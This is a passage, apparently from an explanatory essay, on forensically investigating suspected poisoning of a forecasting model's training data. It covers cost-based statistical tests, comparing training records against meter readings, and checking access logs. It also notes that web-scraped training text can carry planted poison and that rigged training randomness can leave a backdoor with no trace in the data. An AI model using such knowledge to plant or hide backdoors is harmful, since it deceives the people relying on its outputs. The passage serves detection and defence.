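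After the fact, it is easy to find someone who could benefit from a forecast error, such as an electricity seller when the forecast is too high. A more demanding test is whether the error is unusually costly for its size and duration. To check for an attack like GridTroj, the operator could simulate many other errors of the same size and duration and compare their costs. If the actual error costs more than 99 percent of them, bad luck is a less convincing explanation, though she would have to account for how many substations and hours she had searched before finding it.

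The data's history can separate sabotage from accident better than any of these. The operator can compare the training records with the readings stored in the meters. If the meters show the same bulges, the demand may have been real, or the meters may have been faulty or tampered with. If the bulges exist only in the training copy, something changed the records later, and the logs may show whether it was a scheduled conversion program or a person editing records for 90 substations by hand at night. Even then, an intruder may have used a colleague's account.

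Provenance also matters for deciding whom to suspect. A company that collects text from the web can pick up poison that a stranger planted there, so poisoned documents in its training data are not evidence that the company meant harm. And if the attacker rigged the random numbers used in training, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the data's history will contain no sign of tampering. The investigator then needs records of who ran the training, what code they used, and where the random numbers came from.
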